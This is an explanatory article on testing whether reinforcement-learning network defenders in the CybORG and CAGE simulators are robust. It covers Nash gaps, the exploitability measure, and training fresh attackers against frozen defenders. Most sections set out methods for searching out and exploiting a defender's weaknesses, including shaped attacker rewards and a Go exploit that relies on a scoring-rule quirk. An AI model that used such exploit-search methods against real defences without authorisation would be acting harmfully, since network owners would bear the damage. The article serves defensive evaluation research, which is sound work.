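# Measuring how exploitable learned network defenders are, and testing claims that they are robust

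## What it means for a learned network defender to be hard to exploit

An autonomous network defender is a program that watches a computer network for signs of intrusion and decides how to respond, such as by inspecting a machine, killing a process, or wiping and reinstalling a server. Organisations already automate part of this work with playbooks, which are fixed rules that isolate or reinstall a machine when an alert matches a known signature. A learned defender instead learns how to respond through reinforcement learning, which uses trial and error guided by a numerical reward. Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026), in *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, know of no defender in production that learned its responses this way. The evidence for such defenders comes almost entirely from simulators and small test networks, because nobody can let an agent learn from its mistakes during live intrusions.

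Real intruders adapt, so a defender that copes well with one fixed attack may fail against an attacker who has watched it and picked another route. Some researchers therefore train a learning attacker alongside the defender, then describe the finished defender as close to an equilibrium and so hard to exploit. An average score against a familiar attacker is not enough to establish this claim, because the claim is about the most damaging attacker the defender could meet.

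### The simulated networks

Much of this research uses CybORG (Cyber Operations Research Gym), an open-source simulator in which a defender (the blue agent) and an attacker (the red agent) act on the same network. TTCP, a defence research partnership of five English-speaking countries, has used it since 2021 to run public competitions called the CAGE challenges. The organisers supply the network, the attackers and the scoring rule, and entrants supply a defender.

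The network in CAGE Challenge 2 is small, with 13 hosts in three subnets (Bates, Hicks and Mavroudis, 2026, *Beyond Rewards in RL for Cyber Defence*). The first subnet has five user machines, the second has three enterprise hosts and the defender's own machine, and the third has four operational hosts, including the server that the attacker is targeting. Firewalls force the attacker through the subnets in that order. At every time step, the defender receives 52 bits, four for each host, and picks one of 145 actions.

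*On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment* (Kiely, Bowman and colleagues, 2023), the organisers' account of the challenge, explains what those actions do. *Monitor* scans the whole network, and *Analyse* examines one host closely. *Remove* evicts an attacker who has broken into a host but does not yet have root access, meaning full administrative control. *Restore* returns a host to a clean state even if the attacker has root access. The defender can also set up eight kinds of decoy service to slow an attacker down. *Analyse*, *Remove*, *Restore* and the eight decoys each have 13 possible targets, which gives 143 actions. *Monitor* and *Sleep*, which does nothing, bring the total to 145.

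The attacker begins each episode with root access on one user machine, which the defender cannot take away. It then repeats a fixed chain of steps: discover the hosts on a subnet, discover the services on a host, exploit a vulnerability, escalate to root, and finally, on the operational server, disrupt the service with the *Impact* action. Escalation never fails, so the defender can use the lower-penalty *Remove* action only between the exploit and the escalation. After that, it has to use *Restore*.

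At each step, the defender loses 0.1 points for each ordinary host where the attacker has root (except the first foothold), 1 point for each server where the attacker has root, 1 point if the defender used *Restore*, and 10 points if the attacker succeeded with *Impact*. A perfect episode scores zero. The defender's loss is the negative of its total score, so a lower loss is better.

CAGE 2 defenders face two scripted attackers, B-line and Meander. B-line starts with the network's layout and takes the shortest path to the operational server. Meander starts without this information and works through one subnet at a time, trying to get privileged access on every host before it moves on. (A third script, Sleep, does nothing, and tests whether a defender can leave a quiet network alone.) *Adaptive Cyber-Defense for Evolving Attacker Capabilities using Reinforcement Learning and Behavior Trees*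 (2026) describes B-line and Meander as the two fixed policies that CAGE 2 defenders are designed to stop, and the design of the best entries supports this. Kiely and colleagues found that the most effective class was hierarchical agents, in which a selector identifies the attacking script and hands control to a network trained against it. This is a good way to win the competition, but the selector has no specialist to pick against an attacker that resembles neither script.

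In the published scores, which defender is better depends on the opponent. Over 100 steps, one hierarchical entry lost about 16 points against B-line and about 30 against Meander, while an entry built on a single network lost about 30 against B-line and about 22 against Meander. Averaging over the two scripted opponents would hide where each entry is weak.

TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* is larger and less predictable. Five defenders each protect part of a segmented military network, and the number of hosts and services changes from episode to episode. Actions take time, with a *Restore* occupying a defender for five steps. Simulated users do ordinary work on every host, trigger occasional false alerts, and sometimes let an attacker in by opening a phishing email. Most of the penalties arise when those users cannot work. The official evaluation runs 100 episodes of 500 steps against one scripted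 attacker, FiniteStateRedAgent, which tracks its progress on each host and draws its next action from a fixed table of probabilities. The challenge trains only defenders, so anyone who wants a learning attacker has to extend it, as *Evolutionary and Coevolutionary Multi-Agent Design Choices and Dynamics* (2025) does.

### Policies, best responses and equilibrium

A policy is a rule that turns what an agent has observed into its next action, or into probabilities over its next actions. In this field the rule is usually a neural network. A mixture is a set of policies with a probability for each. At the start of an episode, the agent draws one policy according to these probabilities and plays it to the end. The opponent may know the probabilities but does not see which policy the agent drew.

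A game with two defenders and two attackers is enough to show why mixtures matter. The entries are the defender's loss.

| | Attacker A1 | Attacker A2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defender D1 | 2 | 8 |
| Defender D2 | 8 | 2 |

A best response is the policy that does best against one fixed opponent, which may be a mixture of policies. The attacker's best response to D1 is A2, which raises the loss to 8, and its best response to D2 is A1. Whichever single defender the network's owner installs, some attacker causes a loss of 8 points.

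If the defender plays D1 with probability *p* and D2 otherwise, it loses 8 − 6*p* on average to A1 and 2 + 6*p* to A2. Raising *p* lowers the first loss and raises the second by the same amount, so the larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, at *p* = ½. The defender then loses 5 on average, whatever the attacker does. By the same arithmetic, an attacker that mixes A1 and A2 evenly inflicts an average loss of 5 on any defender. The two even mixtures form a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own policy.

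In a zero-sum game, the attacker gains exactly what the defender loses. Whatever the attacker does, an equilibrium defender's average loss never exceeds a fixed number called the value of the game, which is 5 here. This guarantee makes an equilibrium appealing for security because the defender does not need to predict who will attack it.

The usual way to look for a defender that is hard to exploit is co-training, in which attacker and defender learn against each other. Hammar and Stadler (2023) motivate this approach in *Learning Near-Optimal Intrusion Responses Against Dynamic Attackers* by noting that most earlier work trained defenders against static attackers, and that little was known about how those defenders would perform against an attacker that adapts. A learning attacker drops a tactic once the defender can counter it, so the defender cannot rely on memorising one attacker's habits.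 If training reaches a point where neither side can improve further, that point is an equilibrium.

Training need not produce a defender that is hard to exploit. If training on the small game starts with D1 and the two sides take turns learning a best response, the attacker moves to A2, the defender answers with D2, the attacker moves to A1, and the defender returns to D1. This cycle repeats for as long as training continues. Stopping just after the defender's turn gives a single defender that loses only 2 to its current opponent, which looks excellent, but loses 8 to another attacker.

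The standard fix is to keep the old policies. In fictitious self-play, the method that Hammar and Stadler build on, each side learns a best response to the other side's current strategy and plays a mixture of all the best responses it has learned. In the small game, those mixtures approach half and half. *An Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis of Autonomous Cyber-Defence Agents* (Palmer, Swaby and colleagues, 2025) uses a related method, double oracle, which also accumulates best responses.

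Hammar and Stadler found some evidence that co-training the defender with an attacker helps. In their game, the defender decides when to use each of seven defensive measures, which range from revoking user certificates to blocking the gateway altogether. The attacker decides when to start and stop an intrusion, but its commands during the intrusion are drawn at random from a fixed list. As the attacker learned, the co-trained defender improved, while two fixed defences performed steadily worse. One of these acted on any alert, and the other was based on the Snort intrusion detection system. The estimated amount that the two sides could still gain by changing their strategies also shrank to small values, as it should when play approaches an equilibrium. The attacker could learn only its timing, so the result supports the method on a fairly narrow contest.

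### A robustness claim

One robustness claim that needs testing comes from *Nash Q-Network for Multi-Agent Cybersecurity Simulation*, in which Xie, Koh and colleagues (2025) write that their approach yields defence strategies "robust to the range of possible advanced threats".

The method trains attacker and defender together on CAGE 2 as a zero-sum game. A central critic network takes both sides' observations as input and estimates the value of every pair of defender and attacker actions. These values form a payoff table for the current moment. The training program computes the table's Nash equilibrium and moves each side's policy slightly towards that side's strategy in the equilibrium.

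The equilibrium is for the critic's estimated table at a single moment, and the critic has both sides' observations, while the finished defender has only its own. Solving many such tables well would be encouraging, but it does not prove that the two resulting policies form an equilibrium of the whole game, in which each side has to act without knowing what the other has seen.

The experiment does not close that gap either. After 1,000 rounds of training, Xie and colleagues evaluated the defender against B-line alone. Its average reward levelled off near −5,663 over episodes of 1,000 steps, or nearly 6 points lost per step, with a standard deviation of about 4,350. The attacker succeeded with *Impact* about 107 times per episode. The leading CAGE 2 entries lost 11 to 14 points to B-line over a whole 100-step episode, though Xie and colleagues used a further developed version of CybORG and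 much longer episodes, so the two scales may not match. Even an excellent score would have left the claim open, because B-line is a single, fixed attacker, and D1 also looks excellent when it only meets A1.

### Exploitability and the Nash gap

Testing such a claim requires a number that depends on the worst attacker. Write *L*(*d*, *a*) for the average loss of defender *d* against attacker *a*, where both may be mixtures. The best guarantee that any defender can offer is

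`v = min over d of [ max over a of L(d, a) ]`

In a zero-sum game this is the value of the game. The exploitability of a particular defender is the distance between its own worst case and that best guarantee:

`exploitability(d) = max over a of L(d, a) − v`

D1 loses 8 in its worst case and *v* is 5, so its exploitability is 3. D2's exploitability is also 3, and the even mixture's is 0. Without mixtures, *v* would rise to 8, and D1 and D2 would both have an exploitability of 0, as though no defender could do better. Exploitability therefore depends on which defenders the minimum covers. It also depends on the maximum, which covers only the attacker policies that the simulator's action set allows.

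A defender can have low exploitability and still lose heavily. If even the best defender of a network loses 100 points to its worst attacker, a defender that loses 101 to its own worst attacker has an exploitability of only 1. Exploitability also doesn't depend on how hard the damaging attack is to find. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a strong chess program that one clever line of play can beat. That program is exactly as exploitable as one that always resigns.

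In practice *v* is a nuisance, because finding it is in general as hard as finding the best defender. The Nash gap, or NashConv, avoids the problem by looking at a defender and an attacker together. It takes the worst loss that any attacker could inflict on this defender and subtracts the smallest loss that any defender could achieve against this attacker:

`gap(d, a) = max over a' of L(d, a') − min over d' of L(d', a)`

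This formula doesn't use the value of the game, *v*, but its result is never smaller than the defender's exploitability. For a fixed attacker *a*, any defender *d'* loses at least as much to its own worst attacker as it loses to *a*. The smallest loss to *a* therefore cannot exceed the smallest worst-case loss, which is *v*. Because the gap subtracts at most *v*, it is at least as large as the exploitability. A small gap, computed with exact best responses, thus proves that the defender is hard to exploit within the game.

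A large gap proves much less than a small one. The gap is the sum of the defender's exploitability and the amount by which the attacker falls short of inflicting *v* on the defender that does best against it, so a weak attacker inflates the gap. The small game shows this effect, along with several other ways to get a misleading number.

| Pair | Loss now | Attacker's possible gain | Defender's possible gain | Nash gap (sum) | Largest gain | Defender's exploitability |
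|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 against A1 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| D1 against A2 | 8 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| D1 against one part A1, two parts A2 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Even defender mixture against A1 | 5 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Both even mixtures | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the fourth row the defender is perfect and the gap is 3, all of it the attacker's fault.

Papers use the word "exploitability" for different columns. Hammar and Stadler report the sum of both sides' gains, and *Easy as ABCs* (2024), a paper on learning algorithms for games, uses the same definition for a zero-sum pair. Timbers and colleagues divide the sum by the number of players, which halves the figure for the same two policies. *OpenSpiel* (Lanctot, Lockhart and colleagues, 2019), a widely used software library for research on games, does the same. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity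 Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) takes the larger of the two gains and rescales payoffs to run from 0 to 1, so the result is a fraction of the payoff range. In the small game, this rescaling would turn D1's 3 points into 0.5.

Half the sum of the gains, or the larger gain alone, is not guaranteed to be an upper bound on the defender's exploitability. In the third row of the table, both conventions give 2, while the defender's exploitability is 3. In a zero-sum game, exploitability is at most twice the figure either convention gives. A reader has to check which convention and units each paper used before comparing a figure of 0.05 in one with 0.08 in another.

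The attacker's gain alone is the most intuitive figure, but also the most sensitive to its starting point. If the starting point is a scripted attacker, the gain is the drop in the defender's score when a stronger attacker replaces the script. For example, Rice and colleagues ran KEEP, a published CAGE 4 defender, against the standard script and against a more damaging one that they specified by hand, and its average score fell from about −187 to about −1,116. This drop is useful in practice because it measures how much worse the defender does against a better attacker. But it also depends on the script. D1's score drops by 6 when the script is A1 and doesn't drop when the script is A2, because A2 is already its worst opponent. A small drop may therefore mean either that the defender is robust or that the scripted attacker was already doing most of the damage a stronger one could do.

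All of this assumes a zero-sum game, but network defence is not exactly zero-sum. In CAGE 2, the defender loses a point for every *Restore*. If the attacker's reward is the defender's score with the sign flipped, as in the work of Xie and colleagues, the attacker gains a point whenever it provokes a needless reinstallation. A spy or an extortionist would gain nothing from the reinstallation itself. Lanier and colleagues instead give each side its own rewards, which makes the game general-sum.

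A general-sum game is more realistic, but its equilibria guarantee less. It can have several equilibria with different losses for the defender, so there may be no single value to measure against. The attacker's best response maximises the attacker's payoff, which may not hurt the defender most. Suppose an attacker earns 4 from either of two attacks, and the defender loses 5 from the first and 50 from the second. An equilibrium in which the attacker uses the first attack can have a gap of zero, because switching gains the attacker nothing, even though the defender would lose 45 more. Lanier and colleagues describe the equilibrium defender as one that no attacker can exploit by more than the equilibrium's exploitability. In a general-sum game, this limits the attacker's gain but may not limit the defender's loss.

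An owner who cares about the worst case can keep the definition of exploitability given above, because it refers only to the defender's loss. The definition in effect assumes an attacker who only wants to cause damage. This is pessimistic about motives, but it gives an upper bound on the loss that holds whatever the attacker wants.

Neither measure is easy to compute. Finding an exact best response requires searching through everything that could happen in the game, which Timbers and colleagues consider infeasible for large games such as no-limit poker, which has roughly 10^160 decision points. Researchers therefore use trained policies instead. A trained attacker may miss the worst attack, and a trained defender may miss the best defence. Both errors shrink the estimated gap, which can then fall below the exploitability it is supposed to bound.

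## Training a new attacker against the frozen defender

The most direct test of a finished defender is to train a new attacker against it. The attacker starts untrained, faces only this defender, and learns whatever strategy damages it most. This attacker substitutes for the exact best response, which *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games* (2026) describes as intractable to compute in a large simulated network.

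The attacker left over from co-training is a poor substitute for a newly trained one, even if it plays close to an equilibrium. An equilibrium strategy limits its own worst-case losses, but it does not necessarily exploit an opponent's mistakes. In rock-paper-scissors, choosing each move equally often only breaks even on average against someone who always plays rock. Timbers and colleagues found that in Leduc poker, a small card game used to test algorithms, a near-equilibrium strategy won only about 30% of what it could have won from a badly flawed opponent.

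### Freezing the defender

A frozen defender no longer learns, and the tester also has to fix everything else that affects its choices. One easily overlooked setting is whether the defender samples each action from its policy's probabilities or always takes the most likely one. The two options produce different defenders with different worst-case attackers.

McDonald (2023), in *Competitive Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Operations*, trained attackers and defenders on a small CybORG network with five machines and games of 12 steps. Once the attacker exploits the operational server, both sides choose their next actions at the same time, but the simulator carries out the defender's first. If the defender always restores the server immediately, the attacker can repeat the exploit every turn, and the defender is penalized for one *Restore* after another. If the defender always waits,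 the attacker escalates to root and collects its points. Only a defender that randomizes between restoring and waiting is safe from an attacker adapted to its policy, and a tester who sets the defender to always take its most likely action removes that randomness.

Too much randomness also makes a defender easier to exploit. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) tested programs for the board game Diplomacy at several sampling temperatures. Raising the temperature makes a program choose less likely actions more often. All the networks were hardest to exploit at a middle setting of 0.5, which seemed to balance good moves against unpredictability. The tester should therefore freeze the defender with the sampling settings that its owner will deploy. If the defender is a mixture of policies, the attacker must not see which one the simulator has drawn.

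A frozen defender is part of the attacker's environment, just as the firewalls are. Timbers and colleagues point out that fixing one player's policy turns a two-player game into a single-agent problem, and any standard reinforcement learning method can then search for the best response. This is easier than co-training because the defender's policy no longer changes. The attacker still can't see what the defender has detected, so it usually needs some memory of its own past actions and observations.

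### Choosing the attacker's reward and knowledge

The simplest reward for the attacker is the defender's loss. With this zero-sum reward, the attacker searches for the maximum that appears in the definition of exploitability. But an untrained attacker almost never gets any reward. In McDonald's game, an attacker choosing at random among its 19 actions averaged 0.03 points per game against a trained defender, because it has to complete several steps in the right order before it scores.

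A shaped reward adds small payments for progress. Careless shaping changes what the attacker wants: if it earns a bonus each time it captures a host, it may prefer to lose and recapture the same host all day. Palmer and colleagues use potential-based shaping to speed up their search for best responses, which avoids this problem. The method assigns each state *s* a number Φ(*s*) for how promising it looks, such as the number of subnets the attacker has reached, and changes the reward *r* to

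`r + γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)`

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count slightly less. An attacker that gains a subnet receives a bonus, but it pays the bonus back when it loses the subnet. Over a whole episode, the discounted extra terms cancel except for those from the first and last states. If Φ is zero at the end, all that remains is −Φ(start), which no action can change. The best attacker under the shaped reward is therefore also the best under the plain one.

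Some rewards model a particular kind of intruder. Miles's poster on autonomous cyber defence, *AI vs. AI*, describes attackers whose rewards researchers wrote with the offensive security team at BT, a telecoms company. The attackers' strategies included reaching a target as fast as possible and persisting stealthily. Such attackers are useful to a network owner worried about a specific kind of intruder, but they aren't trained to find the worst case. Whatever reward an attacker trains on, the tester has to score the trained attacker by the defender's plain loss.

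The tester also has to decide what the attacker may know about the defender. With black-box access, the attacker only acts and observes, as it would in a normal game. This works on any defender, including one built partly from hand-written rules, and it resembles the position of an intruder who can rehearse against a copy. With access to the defender's weights or action probabilities, the attacker can calculate how the defender would respond to a move before making it. This access is fair because the maximum in the definition already covers every attacker policy, including the one that someone with the weights would choose. The weights make the worst attack easier to find but don't make it more effective.

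An attacker that knows hidden facts about the current episode, such as which services are decoys, may do more damage than any attacker could within the rules. Its score would then overstate the defender's worst case.

### Searching for the worst attack

A new attacker can start from scratch or from an existing policy, such as the attacker that the defender trained with. Starting from that attacker helps because it can already complete an intrusion, but it also tends to keep the new attacker close to tactics that the defender has learned to counter. An attacker trained from scratch is more independent but may never learn to complete an intrusion. Since the two approaches fail in different ways, there is a good case for running both.

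The oracle, the procedure that searches for the attack, usually uses reinforcement learning because it needs only the simulator. Reinforcement learning struggles when each move combines many smaller choices. *CyGym* (2025) studies a network game in which an action can cover any subset of the devices, so even 20 devices allow more than a million subsets. Its oracle chooses actions with a beam search, which builds an action piece by piece and keeps only the few versions with the highest learned value estimates.

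Tree search tries sequences of moves in a copy of the simulator before committing to one. It suits attacks whose first steps look pointless, but the tester needs a simulator that can return to a saved state and some way of guessing hidden information. A large language model can also write the attacker as ordinary code. The model may have learned useful attack patterns, and a person can read the resulting exploit, but the search covers only the strategies the model generates.

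Training from several random seeds guards against one unlucky run. For example, McDonald tested the best defender from the CybORG experiment by freezing it and training four new attackers from scratch with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. Each attacker trained for 100 rounds of 5,120 games, though earlier policies in the same experiment had stopped improving within 62 rounds. The attackers' scores sometimes collapsed temporarily, which is a good reason to save copies during training and keep the best one instead of the last.

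The strongest attacker scored 5.36 points per game in training and 5.38 over 1,000 new games. The new games are necessary because the highest of several noisy scores usually slightly overstates that attacker's true average. This defender's worst result against the attackers already in McDonald's pool was 5.39, so half a million games of dedicated training produced no more damaging attacker. This is encouraging, but all four attackers used the same algorithm and settings as the attackers the defender had trained with, so they may miss the same weaknesses.

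### Why the result is only a lower bound

Any legal attacker does at most as much damage as the worst one:

`L(d, fresh attacker) ≤ max over a of L(d, a)`

The loss that a newly trained attacker inflicts on the frozen defender is a lower bound on the defender's worst-case loss. If the attacker fails, the search may still have missed attacks that would succeed. In *A Scalable Approach to Solving Simulation-Based Network Security Games*, as in most work of this kind, the "best response" is whatever policy exists when training converges or reaches a fixed number of steps. A shorter training run would often make the same defender look safer. Similarly, a defender with a lower measured loss than its rival isn't necessarily more robust, since it may have faced a weaker attacker.

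An estimated Nash gap inherits this shortfall and adds another, because the defender's oracle may miss the best defence. Leaving noise aside, the estimate can only be too small, while the exact gap remains an upper bound on exploitability:

`estimated gap ≤ exact gap`

`exploitability ≤ exact gap`

These two lines don't guarantee that the estimated gap is still an upper bound on the exploitability. In the small game from the previous section, if D1 is playing A1 and the attacker's oracle fails to find A2, the estimated gap is 2 − 2 = 0, but D1's exploitability is still 3.

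A large estimate is still informative because the exact gap must be at least as large. McDonald also trained new defenders against the best frozen attacker, which cut that attacker's average to 4.02 points over 1,000 games. The estimated gap between the two frozen policies is therefore 5.38 − 4.02 = 1.36 points. In a zero-sum game like this one, an optimal pair would have produced a gap of about zero. At least one of the policies therefore has room to improve, although McDonald expected the two scores to differ and describes both policies as accurate approximations of optimal play. The gap does not show which policy could be improved.

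### Local best response and its learned successor

Poker researchers found early that best responses were intractable to compute, and their first workable oracle used no learning. *Equilibrium Approximation Quality of Current No-Limit Poker Bots* (Lisý and Bowling, 2016) introduced this oracle, called local best response, which plays against a frozen poker program and looks only one action ahead.

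The method keeps a probability for each of the 1,326 two-card hands that the opponent might hold. After every action by the opponent, it multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the frozen program would have acted this way with that hand, and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. This is Bayes' rule, and it needs access to the program's action probabilities. The method then puts a value on each possible bet *b*, on the assumption that nobody bets again afterwards:

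`value(b) = f × pot + (1 − f) × [ w × (pot + b) − (1 − w) × (c + b) ]`

Here *f* is the probability that the opponent folds, *w* is the probability of winning the hand if it doesn't, and *c* is the number of chips needed to match the opponent's last bet. The method picks the action with the highest value, or folds if no action has a positive value. The assumption about future betting is crude, but the resulting play is legal, so its average winnings are a lower bound on how exploitable the opponent is.

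That bound exposed large weaknesses in the best poker programs of the day that years of matches between them had not revealed. The top three programs in a 2016 competition had finished within 24 thousandths of a big blind per hand of one another (the big blind is the larger forced bet). Lisý and Bowling tested the second and third of these, plus two earlier programs from the University of Alberta. Each lost more than 3,180 thousandths per hand in its worst case, with 97.5% confidence, whereas a player who folded every hand would lose 750.

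The size of the bound depended heavily on how Lisý and Bowling set up local best response. When it could choose among 56 bet sizes throughout the hand, it won 619 thousandths of a big blind per hand from one of the Alberta programs. When it had to check or call during the first two rounds of betting, it won 5,062. Extra options can hurt local best response because it is greedy and bets big before it has learned enough about the opponent's hand, whereas they can never hurt an exact best response.

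Timbers and colleagues replaced the hand-made assumption about the future with a learned one. Their oracle works much like AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess and Go by playing against itself, except that the oracle's opponent never changes. Before each move, the oracle samples a possible hidden state, such as the opponent's cards, from the exact probabilities implied by the frozen policy and the play so far. It then follows a promising line of play until the game ends or a neural network estimates the result. It repeats this hundreds of times (800 in the card games) and chooses a move based on how often the search tried each one. The network learns to predict the search's choices and the final results, so later searches start from better guesses. The search never uses the real hidden state, which would give it an illegal advantage.

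In Go, this oracle found an exploit against an AlphaZero-style program that the team had trained, whose network won every game against two established Go programs. The oracle learned to steer the game towards an almost full board where the target gave itself a high chance of winning. The target then passed and lost on the count. However, the exploit relies on the scoring rule common in computer Go. Human players would have removed the oracle's dead stones and given the win to the target.

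In chess, the oracle beat an early copy of the target but none of the copies saved after 100,000 or more training updates. This was the oracle's failure, since the targets' networks, playing without search, couldn't beat even the lowest level of the chess program Stockfish. Timbers and colleagues think the oracle never happened to win a game against the later copies, so it had no wins to learn from. They repeated the experiment and got similar results. Agreement between seeds is therefore weak evidence that a target has no exploitable weakness, since every run can get stuck at the same point.

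The same search would be difficult to apply to a network defender because the oracle has to list everything the opponent might privately know, with a probability for each entry. A CAGE 2 defender receives 52 bits at every step, so the list of possible histories could soon become unmanageable. Reinforcement learning without search doesn't need the list, but it can fail, as the chess oracle did, if the attacker never gets a first success to learn from.

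### Negative exploitability

If the oracle, the training process that searches for a best-response attacker, fails, the defender can easily look robust. Miles's poster reports results from a BAE Systems framework that combines several generations of defenders into a weighted mixture. Miles defines exploitability as the attacker's gain from switching from its current tactics to an approximate best response. On CAGE 2, the mixture's estimated exploitability fell from 39.52 to −12.50, which Miles describes as a 132% reduction and as "red unable to win". Miles interprets a value of zero or less as meaning that the attacker could not find such a response, which is the outcome the developers wanted.

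But a true best response can't have a negative gain. The attacker can always keep its current strategy, for a gain of zero. If that strategy is a mixture, at least one policy in it does as well as the average, and the attacker can use that one. Martin and Sandholm (2023) state in *ApproxED* that exploitability is non-negative everywhere and zero precisely at a Nash equilibrium, so it can't fall by 132%.

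What the −12.50 measures is the oracle. Leaving aside sampling noise, the measured gain equals the true gain minus the oracle's shortfall, meaning the damage that the best attack would have added to what the oracle found:

`−12.50 = true gain − shortfall`

The oracle fell short by 12.50 points if the true gain is 0, and by 42.50 if it is 30. The figure is consistent with both, but the defender is excellent in the first case and badly flawed in the second.

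The initial gain of 39.52 is much better evidence, because it comes from finding an attacker that did that much more damage. The later defender may well be stronger, and if both tests had the same training budget, it is at least a harder target for this oracle. But part of the fall in the gain could also come from a higher baseline, since the attackers improve during the process too. A gain of zero also doesn't mean that the attacker is "unable to win", because its existing tactics might still be doing plenty of damage.

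Poker offers a case where the right answer is known. Lisý and Bowling tested a program that used complete information about the cards but considered only a few bet sizes. An exact best response limited to those bets wins 90 thousandths of a big blind per hand against it. Local best response, limited to the same bets, lost 536, which by the poster's reading would have meant the program was unbeatable. When Lisý and Bowling let local best response use all 56 bet sizes in the last two rounds, it won 2,403.

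*DeepStack* (2017), which describes one of the first programs to beat professional players at no-limit poker, handles a negative result better. The local best response test lost to DeepStack by more than 350 thousandths of a big blind per game. The paper gives two possible explanations, that the test needs a more sophisticated search or that DeepStack is much less exploitable, and doesn't choose between them.

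The tester can easily keep the gain from falling below zero, apart from noise, by including the current attackers among the candidates and taking the strongest. The result is then "no better attacker found", and the raw −12.50 should be reported next to it as a warning about the oracle.

### Checking the oracle

A failed attack is evidence that a defender is robust only if the oracle has succeeded elsewhere. The cleanest way to check the oracle is to test it on a game small enough to compute the best attack exactly. With the defender frozen, a program can work backwards from every possible ending and choose the best action in each situation the attacker can distinguish. Timbers and colleagues made this comparison and found that their oracle, using a neural network, recovered 94% to 97% of the exact Nash gap in Liar's Dice and 86% to 93% in Leduc poker.

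Success on a toy game may not carry over to larger games, though. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games* that small and large games require different skills. In a small game, a player meets the same few situations repeatedly and can learn each one precisely, but in a large game it must handle situations it has never seen. They released software that computes exact exploitability for five much larger games: a version of Liar's Dice, and four variants of tic-tac-toe and the board game Hex in which players can't see each other's moves. The games have between 6 and 27 million distinguishable situations, and each calculation takes about 30 to 90 seconds. These games would be a much harder test of an attacker oracle than Leduc poker.

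Rudolph and colleagues used the software to rank seven learning algorithms. They tried 50 settings of each algorithm in every game, then reran the best five settings with ten new seeds, for about 7,000 training runs in all. The deep-learning versions of double oracle and fictitious play did not outperform ordinary policy gradient methods such as PPO. Double oracle was mostly uncompetitive. In one game, with the same settings, it found an exact equilibrium with some seeds but not others.

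This matters for network defence because Palmer and colleagues build on double oracle, and Hammar and Stadler on fictitious play. Both methods are proven to approach an equilibrium, but the proofs assume exact best responses and enough rounds. With learned responses and a finite budget, knowing how a defender was trained is little help in judging how exploitable it is. The ranking is less certain because four of the five games resemble one another, the experiments covered only the original versions of double oracle and fictitious play, and every run stopped at 10 million steps, when most algorithms were probably still improving.

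Some research on game-playing algorithms now routinely uses exact evaluation. *NashDreamer* (2026) queries its trained network in every situation that can arise, then computes exact best responses over the full game tree. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) computes them with linear programming, and warns that brittle programs can score well in tests against fixed opponents.

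Network games occasionally allow something similar. In the intrusion game of *Automated Security Response through Online Learning with Adaptive Conjectures* (2024), if the network has a single server, both sides have best responses that depend only on whether a quantity crosses a threshold. A tester could then find a best response by tuning a few thresholds instead of training a large neural network, and use it to check a general-purpose attacker oracle.

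On a full-size game, the tester can check an attacker by planting a weakness of known size in the defender. Lisý and Bowling did this with a poker player that always calls. The exact best response wins about 50 big blinds per hand from it, by waiting for all the cards and then betting everything on any hand more likely to win than lose. Local best response won only 34 when it could bet in every round, because it went all in too soon, and 49 when it had to wait for the last two rounds. For CAGE 2, a tester could stop a good defender from ever restoring one enterprise server and write a script that exploits this. A fresh attacker that does less damage than the script has failed the test. Some planted weaknesses should require a long and patient attack, since any oracle will find the easy ones.

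The tester should also plot the damage against the training budget. If the curve is still rising when training stops, the final figure is too low. A flat curve is harder to interpret, because the chess oracle would have produced one too. The curve also shows how hard an exploit is to find, which exploitability doesn't measure but an owner may care about. When the Go program searched more deeply before each move, the oracle took significantly longer to beat it.

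The tester can run several different oracles and keep the result that is worst for the defender. Each result is a lower bound on exploitability, so the largest is too, and adding an oracle can never lower it. Timbers and colleagues compared two oracles, their learned search and local best response, by running each against three simple poker players whose exact Nash gaps are known.

| Frozen poker player | Share found by local best response | Share found by learned search | Better of the two |
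|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | 99.7% | 100% | 100% |
| Always calls | 99.1% | 69% | 99.1% |
| Acts at random | 64.6% | 98.9% | 98.9% |

Each oracle misses about a third of the gap on one of the players, but the better result for each player misses no more than about 1%. Local best response does well against the player that always calls because it assumes everyone will check or call for the rest of the hand, as this player does. *OpenHoldem* (2020), a set of poker benchmarks, similarly pairs local best response with an attacker trained by reinforcement learning.

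Combining the two oracles works because they have different weaknesses. Four PPO attackers with identical settings offer much less protection, especially against a defender that was trained with PPO attackers. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Finding Non-Exploitable Strategies* (2022), which studies two-player Atari games, uses a learned oracle to supply opponents during training and a separate routine for the final evaluation, which computes the best response from the game's true rules and rewards. Few network simulators are small enough to compute a best response this way, but a tester can at least choose an oracle that the defender's developers didn't train against.

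## What new attackers have done to published defenders

Researchers have rarely trained a new attacker against a finished network defender. *Trident* (Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues, 2026) reports that evaluations of learned defenders rely almost exclusively on static, scripted attackers. Most studies that did train a new attacker tested it against defenders that had trained only against scripted ones. Even fewer studies have tested co-trained defenders, and the clearest of these tests is in McDonald's master's thesis, which used a network of only five machines.

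### Defenders that trained with a learning attacker

McDonald used fictitious play to produce 100 generations of attackers and defenders. In each generation, a new defender trained against all the earlier attackers, and then a new attacker trained to exploit that defender.

To measure progress, McDonald played every defender against every attacker in the pool, with 50 games per pairing, and recorded each defender's worst average. The thesis defines a defender's exploitability as the difference between its worst average and the lowest worst average of any defender. Exploitability fell steeply over the first few generations and slowly afterwards, and was close to zero for most defenders from about generation 80 onwards. But zero only means that a defender was as good as the best one in the pool, generation 82.

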